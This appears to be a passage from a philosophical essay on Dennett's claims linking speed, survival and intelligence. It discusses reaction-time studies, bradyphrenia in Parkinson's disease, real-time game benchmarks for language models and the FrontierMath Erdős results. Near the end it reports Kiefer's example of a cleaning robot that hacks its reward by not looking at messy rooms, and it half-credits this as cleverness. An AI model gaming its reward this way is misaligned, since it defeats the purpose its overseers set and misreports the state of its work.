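They then connected each model to a small circuit that chooses between two options. One group of cells gathers evidence for option A and another for option B, and each suppresses the other until one wins. With weaker, more synchronised input, the circuit took longer to decide, so it used more evidence and was right more often. With stronger input, one group could win too early, based on poor evidence. The models of people with higher scores on the matrix test made fewer mistakes and took longer to decide, as those people had on hard questions.

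The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the reversal. Among individuals, response time had a correlation of only 0.13 with average synchrony in the brain scans, so synchrony accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation. The large correlations appeared when the researchers averaged people in groups. They acknowledge that many other mechanisms could fit the same data. People with more synchronised brains were also slower on both easy and hard questions, so the mechanism explains a generally slow and careful style better than why high scorers are quick on easy questions. Schirner and colleagues suggest that good reasoning depends on being able to switch between fast and slow thinking. In the earlier example, a good reasoner would act like the reactor on easy problems and like the planner on hard ones.

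They say their results challenge the idea that intelligent people have faster brains. But the time someone spends on a problem is the number of mental steps multiplied by the time per step. Suppose one person solves a problem in 100 steps of half a second each, taking 50 seconds, while another guesses after 30 steps of 0.7 seconds each, taking 21 seconds. The person who solved it took longer overall, although each of her steps was faster. So the reversal doesn't rule out the view that speed underlies intelligence. *The relationship between mental speed and mental abilities* cites a manuscript by Schubert, Hagemann and Frischkorn that states this view in its title, "General intelligence is little more than the speed of higher-order processing". The reversal does show that taking longer over a hard problem isn't a sign of low intelligence.

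### Slowed thinking in Parkinson's disease

Dennett wondered in passing whether certain patients with Parkinson's disease are demented, or whether their brains are "just terribly slowed down but otherwise normal". He added that a mere change of pace would be just as crippling. A patient whose brain was only slowed down would be a human version of his slow machine, though slowed far less.

Doctors call slowed thinking bradyphrenia. It is hard to measure in Parkinson's disease because the disease also slows movement, so a patient who presses a key late may have decided on time. Depression and old age can also slow people down. *Bradyphrenia and Tachyphrenia in Idiopathic Parkinsonism Appear, in Part, Iatrogenic* (2023) uses the term only for slowing beyond what these factors and any general loss of mental ability would explain, and reports such slowing in patients. Not all researchers have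 found it. According to *Phenomenology and management of cognitive and behavioral disorders in Parkinson's disease* (2006), researchers had clearly demonstrated slowing only on demanding tests, where the cause might be trouble choosing a strategy.

If a patient's brain were normal but slow, every mental step should take longer, so the delay should be greater on more complex tasks. Suppose healthy people need 300 milliseconds for a simple task and 600 for a complex one. A patient whose brain takes 50% longer would need 450 and 900, a delay of 150 milliseconds on the simple task and 300 on the complex one. If the patient were slower only at seeing the signal and moving the hand, the delay would be about the same on both tasks.

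*Components determining the slowness of information processing in Parkinson's disease* (2021) fits the second pattern better. In the study, 48 patients on medication and 53 healthy people did five reaction tasks. The patients were slower on every task, but their delay did not grow sharply as the tasks became more complex. When the researchers separated the stages of each response, they found slowing in movement, perception and sustained alertness, but no difference in the time taken to make decisions, search a display or ignore distractions.

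*Redefining Non-Motor Symptoms in Parkinson's Disease* (2025) describes some patients without dementia who think slowly and are also less flexible, often with no obvious memory loss. A patient who has trouble changing strategy differs from a healthy person in more than speed, and extra time might not be enough for her to perform as well.

So some patients are slowed without being demented, but "otherwise normal" is too simple a description for all of them. A patient can also develop both conditions. *Reliability and validity of the Roche PD Mobile Application for remote monitoring* (2022) notes that slowing can appear up to five years before a diagnosis of dementia. Doctors usually diagnose dementia only when a decline in mental abilities disrupts daily life, so Dennett's concern with coping is relevant to the diagnosis. But they also look for the decline itself, and slowness alone isn't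 enough.

### From small differences to a millionfold

Among people, speed and reasoning ability are related, but a person can have one without the other. The differences in speed are small, though. In Gonthier's group with no time limit, the fastest student finished in about 4 minutes and the slowest in about 30, less than eight times as long. Slow and fast people may also differ in age, health, motivation and brain wiring, whereas Dennett's two machines differ only in speed.

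The human trend cannot be extrapolated to his slow machine. Suppose human reaction times average 0.3 seconds, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 0.05 seconds, and have a correlation of −0.40 with IQ. Each extra 0.05 seconds then goes with an IQ about 6 points lower. A machine that answered every question correctly but reacted a million times more slowly than average, in 300,000 seconds, would have a predicted IQ of about minus 36 million.

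## Machines that have no life to preserve

Computers can differ in speed far more than people do, and most of them do nothing to keep themselves running, so they are a better test of the claims about timing and survival. Dennett was willing to bet a considerable sum that if he ever saw something getting around in the world with the real-time cleverness of C-3PO, the humanoid robot in *Star Wars*, an organic brain would be controlling it, either on the spot or from a distance.

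The bet rests on proposition (D), his suspicion that electronic computers may be too slow for the job. He could lose it without giving up the timing claim, since an electronic C-3PO would meet the same deadlines as a person. Such a robot would be more awkward for the survival claim, provided it had no need to look after itself. (C-3PO is a poor example in this respect, because he spends much of the films worrying about being destroyed.)

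### How the bet stands

In April 2025, an autonomous drone built at Delft University of Technology beat three former world champions in a race in Abu Dhabi, using one camera and an onboard computer. It reached about 95 kilometres an hour, fast enough to cover more than six metres in the quarter of a second a person takes to react. The year before, a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind won 13 of 29 matches against people but lost every match against the most advanced players. So electronics is fast enough for at least some tasks that test the limits of human reactions.

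These machines are still a long way from C-3PO. A racing drone needs little information beyond the position of the next gates and its own motion. In his chapter, Dennett imagines designers taking this kind of shortcut. They replace a whole visual system with a stand-in that can give only 256 different reports, or eight bits, and bet that this will be enough for planning actions. That bet is fairly safe on a race course but would be a bad one in a crowded market.

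Chilson and Schwitzgebel call a mixture of superhuman and subhuman abilities that no person would have "strange intelligence". A self-driving car couldn't make a legal chess move even with the board in full view of its camera, and the best chess program couldn't find its way to city hall. They warn against inferring broad ability from success at one kind of task, or treating one silly mistake as proof that a system has no general intelligence.

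C-3PO also talks, and machines can now reply about as fast as people do. OpenAI reported in 2024 that its GPT-4o model answered speech in about a third of a second on average. But nobody has publicly shown a robot that combines conversation, movement and good sense with anything like C-3PO's range. At a Tesla event in October 2024, humanoid robots served drinks and chatted with guests, but people were partly controlling them remotely, as Dennett would have expected.

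Dennett hasn't lost his bet yet, but his reason for making it looks weaker than it did in 1987. Electronic machines can now do several of the separate things he listed, such as seeing, acting and talking, at human speed or faster. They have trouble doing something both difficult and unfamiliar in time.

### Thinking while the world moves

Language models, which are programs trained to produce text, can reason about many subjects, but they reason by writing, which takes time. Most tests don't measure the effect of this delay, because nothing happens until the model has finished. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested models on three simple video games that advance at a fixed rate, without waiting for the model. If the model hasn't chosen a move in time, the game makes a default one, such as continuing in the same direction.

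In Freeway, the player crosses eight lanes of traffic. In Snake, the player steers a growing snake towards food that soon disappears, avoiding walls and the snake's own body. In Overcooked, the player makes soup with a partner who won't wait. The researchers measured time in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one after another, so that the results wouldn't depend on the computer.

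The experiment compared a planner with a reactor, much like the two agents in the earlier deadline example. The planner, DeepSeek's R1 model, reasoned at length and then produced a series of moves. The reactor, DeepSeek's V3, gave a short answer at every step. The table shows their scores at medium difficulty, on a scale where 1 is the best result any agent achieved.

| Agent | Tokens per step | Freeway | Snake | Overcooked |
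|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 32,000 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| Planner | 16,000 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Planner | 8,000 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Planner | 4,000 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Reactor | any of these | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The planner's average score over the three games fell from 0.92 at the slowest pace to 0.05 at the fastest. The reactor stayed at 0.39 because it always answered in time. Long reasoning therefore gave the planner a large advantage at the slowest pace but left it well behind the reactor at the fastest. In one game of Snake, the planner correctly worked out that going for the nearest food would trap the snake, but it was reasoning about a position that was already two steps old. The reactor went straight for the food and crashed three steps later.

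Even the fastest pace was slow by human standards. Wen and colleagues measured about 0.047 seconds per token, so the model took around three minutes to generate 4,000 tokens. Most people could play a decent game of Snake with three minutes for each move. A faster game would offset the speed gained from newer models and faster chips.

Speed didn't make up for poor reasoning either. At a fixed pace of 8,000 tokens per step, the reactor's average score dropped from 0.89 on easy versions of the games to 0.15 on hard ones. The best results under time pressure came from running both models at once, with the reactor reading the planner's unfinished reasoning before each move. Together they scored 0.90 at the slowest pace and 0.58 at the fastest, although neither model wrote any faster than before.

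A later experiment comes closer to Dennett's slow machine. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained copies of one small language model to play Frogger, another game about crossing a road. One copy learned in a version that waited for each move. Another learned in a version that kept moving, at a pace the researchers gradually increased, and received each new position while it was still reasoning. Both copies then had to cross the road and come back, which neither had practised.

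With 400 tokens between moves, the copy trained in a world that waited for its moves won 49 per cent of its games, and the copy trained under time pressure won 95 per cent. With 50 tokens, the first copy won none and the second won 69 per cent. All of the first copy's losses happened because a car hit it while it was still working out its move, not because it made a bad one.

Dennett's two machines run the same program at different speeds, whereas these two copies ran at the same speed, measured in tokens, but had learned different programs. The gap between 0 and 69 per cent therefore comes from knowing when to stop thinking, a skill that Dennett's example leaves out. This skill could reasonably be called part of intelligence, because it requires judging how much a little more thought is worth. But it is different from speed, since a slow machine could have it too.

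The results fit Dennett's restricted view quite well. He could say that the copy trained in a waiting world has some practical intelligence at one pace and none at another. The results count against the stronger version of the timing claim, which would deny that the copy was intelligent in any sense at the faster pace, even though it made no reasoning errors there. However, the experiment was small, with one model of four billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and two flat, simple games.

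### Problems that can wait

A mathematical problem stays the same however long anyone thinks about it. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of them, and *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 conjectures that he posed or popularized. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them from the 652 still open in August 2026. He looked for the most difficult and interesting problems, and included only those whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a leading journal.

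To solve a problem, a model had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It had no internet access and no human help, but could consult an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, one after 15 hours and one after 16. The other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) solved none. Astra's unsuccessful attempts ran out of money rather than time. In further attempts, with larger budgets and less uniform conditions, it solved three more, and the longest successful attempt took 84 hours. These experiments cost over $220,000 in all, and most of the remaining problems were still unsolved after two to five attempts each.

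Part of the difficulty is the format. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier AI proof that took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a theorem the proof needed. The scores may therefore underestimate what the models can do. By 29 October, the list of solutions in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the web page for the test, had grown to 17 of the 68. The list includes solutions from any source, and many came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

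One of the three extra problems that Astra solved dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. It asks for sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same total. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that, however many numbers such a set contained, its largest number could be smaller than that of the powers of two only by some fixed factor. Astra disproved this by showing that large enough sets can beat any fixed factor. Its cheapest solution took 27 hours and cost $405, too much to count towards the official score.

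It is hard to deny that this took intelligence, yet the system that did it had no life to preserve and nothing to lose by failing. This leaves the origin claim unaffected, but anyone who defends the survival claim has to explain why work that would earn a human mathematician admiration doesn't count as intelligence when a machine does it.

The timing claim also holds, though it requires very little speed in this case. A machine a thousand times slower than Astra would have needed about three years to solve the 1931 problem, which had been open for 95 years. A machine a million times slower would have needed about 3,000 years, and mathematicians might have lost interest by then, but the checker would still have accepted its proof. The 72-hour limit was a rule of the test rather than a requirement of the mathematics, like the time limits in Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's test.

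### Borrowed intelligence

One defence of the survival claim is that the intelligence in such proofs is second-hand. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and people evolved under threat from predators. Bruiger's view that a tool's intelligence belongs to its maker seems more plausible here than for a chess program, because a language model absorbs so much of what people have worked out.

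If this means that the models merely copy, unsolved problems can test it, because nobody had published a complete solution that Astra could have memorised. Astra also solved some problems several times by different routes, which a system reciting something would be unlikely to do. On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom found three distinct arguments among its six disproofs of one conjecture, and three among its four proofs of another.

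They are careful not to overstate how original the proofs are, though, because solutions to open problems often combine known ideas, and even a famous problem may need only a small adjustment that everyone had missed. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* describes a case that looks more original. The model apparently found a solution in about 80 minutes, and the mathematician Terence Tao commented that it revealed an undescribed connection between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of Markov processes, which are sequences of random steps. Formal checking was still under way when the article was written, so this case is less certain than the proofs in Lean.

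The defender may mean only that the models couldn't have existed without people. That is true, but it concerns where the models came from. Human mathematicians also learn nearly everything they know from other people's writing, and we still credit them with their theorems. None of the people whose writing Astra learned from had found its disproof, which would be strange if the credit belonged to them.

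A stricter test would be to train a system without any human writing. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess this way in 2017, playing against itself with only the rules, and beat one of the strongest chess programs of the time. Nobody knows whether a system could become broadly capable without human text. If none ever did, that would show that broad ability requires learning from human text, but not that systems that learn from it are unintelligent.

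### Training as a kind of selection

Another defence is that these machines have something like an evolutionary history. Schneider and colleagues had their model play in batches of eight attempts, and the training method made the choices in the better attempts more likely. This resembles natural selection, in which variation arises first and the successful variants persist. If the resemblance is close enough, a trained model has functions in much the same sense as a heart does.

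But training selects for whatever the designers reward, which need not be survival. A model whose frog gets run over scores zero, then plays again with slightly different settings. In one of the Snake tasks, the snake has to eat boulders and avoid apples. An animal could not live on that diet, but a model can be trained towards this goal like any other. The function of a model trained to prove theorems would be to prove theorems. So if the comparison with selection works, it gives machines functions unrelated to staying alive.

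Companies copy their successful models and retire the weak ones, so someone defending the view that intelligence depends on survival could argue that a model survives by being useful. Corkscrews also survive in this sense, so the argument redefines "survival" to mean only that people keep what works. The narrower claim that only something like selection can produce intelligence can be tested, because a hand-written program that matched a trained one across many tasks would refute it.

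### Stakes of one's own

The more promising premise from the discussion of evolution was that intelligence requires goals of one's own. On this view, Astra answered questions that mattered to Erdős and Bloom but not to Astra, and solving problems set by others isn't intelligence unless the solver has something at stake.

Adamczewski and Bloom partly support this reply. They note that their test measures how well machines solve problems, not how well they find them, and that finding problems is harder in much of mathematics. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (the smaller results on which a proof depends) is often much harder than proving them. A defender of the reply could predict that machines with nothing at stake will remain poor at finding questions worth asking. Mathematicians could test this by judging questions without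 knowing whether they came from people or machines.

Kiefer predicts instead that systems without real motivation will be prone to reward hacking, which means getting a reward in a way that defeats its purpose. In his example, a cleaning robot is rewarded when its camera registers no mess, so it avoids looking at untidy rooms. Engineers could test this by building pairs of similar robots, making one of each pair maintain itself as Man and Damasio propose, and counting how often each hacks its reward. It is less clear what the result would show about intelligence. A robot that looks away from the mess has found an efficient way to earn its reward, and people who are paid per phone call sometimes do the same by making many short calls. The fault seems to lie in the robot's goal, and exploiting that goal might take some cleverness.

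Some defenders would say that a system wasn't intelligent even if it asked excellent questions and cleaned every room honestly, because none of this mattered to it. No experiment could count against that position, since it makes caring part of the meaning of "intelligent". People may define the word this way, but they then need another word for what Astra did with the 1931 problem.

Something could also "matter" to a machine in the sense that the machine feels it. The reply is then about consciousness, and the games and proofs are not evidence about that, because they show only what a system does. When Searle said that a successful robot might be a "total zombie", Dennett objected that by that standard left-handed people might be zombies too, and that asking them would not help.
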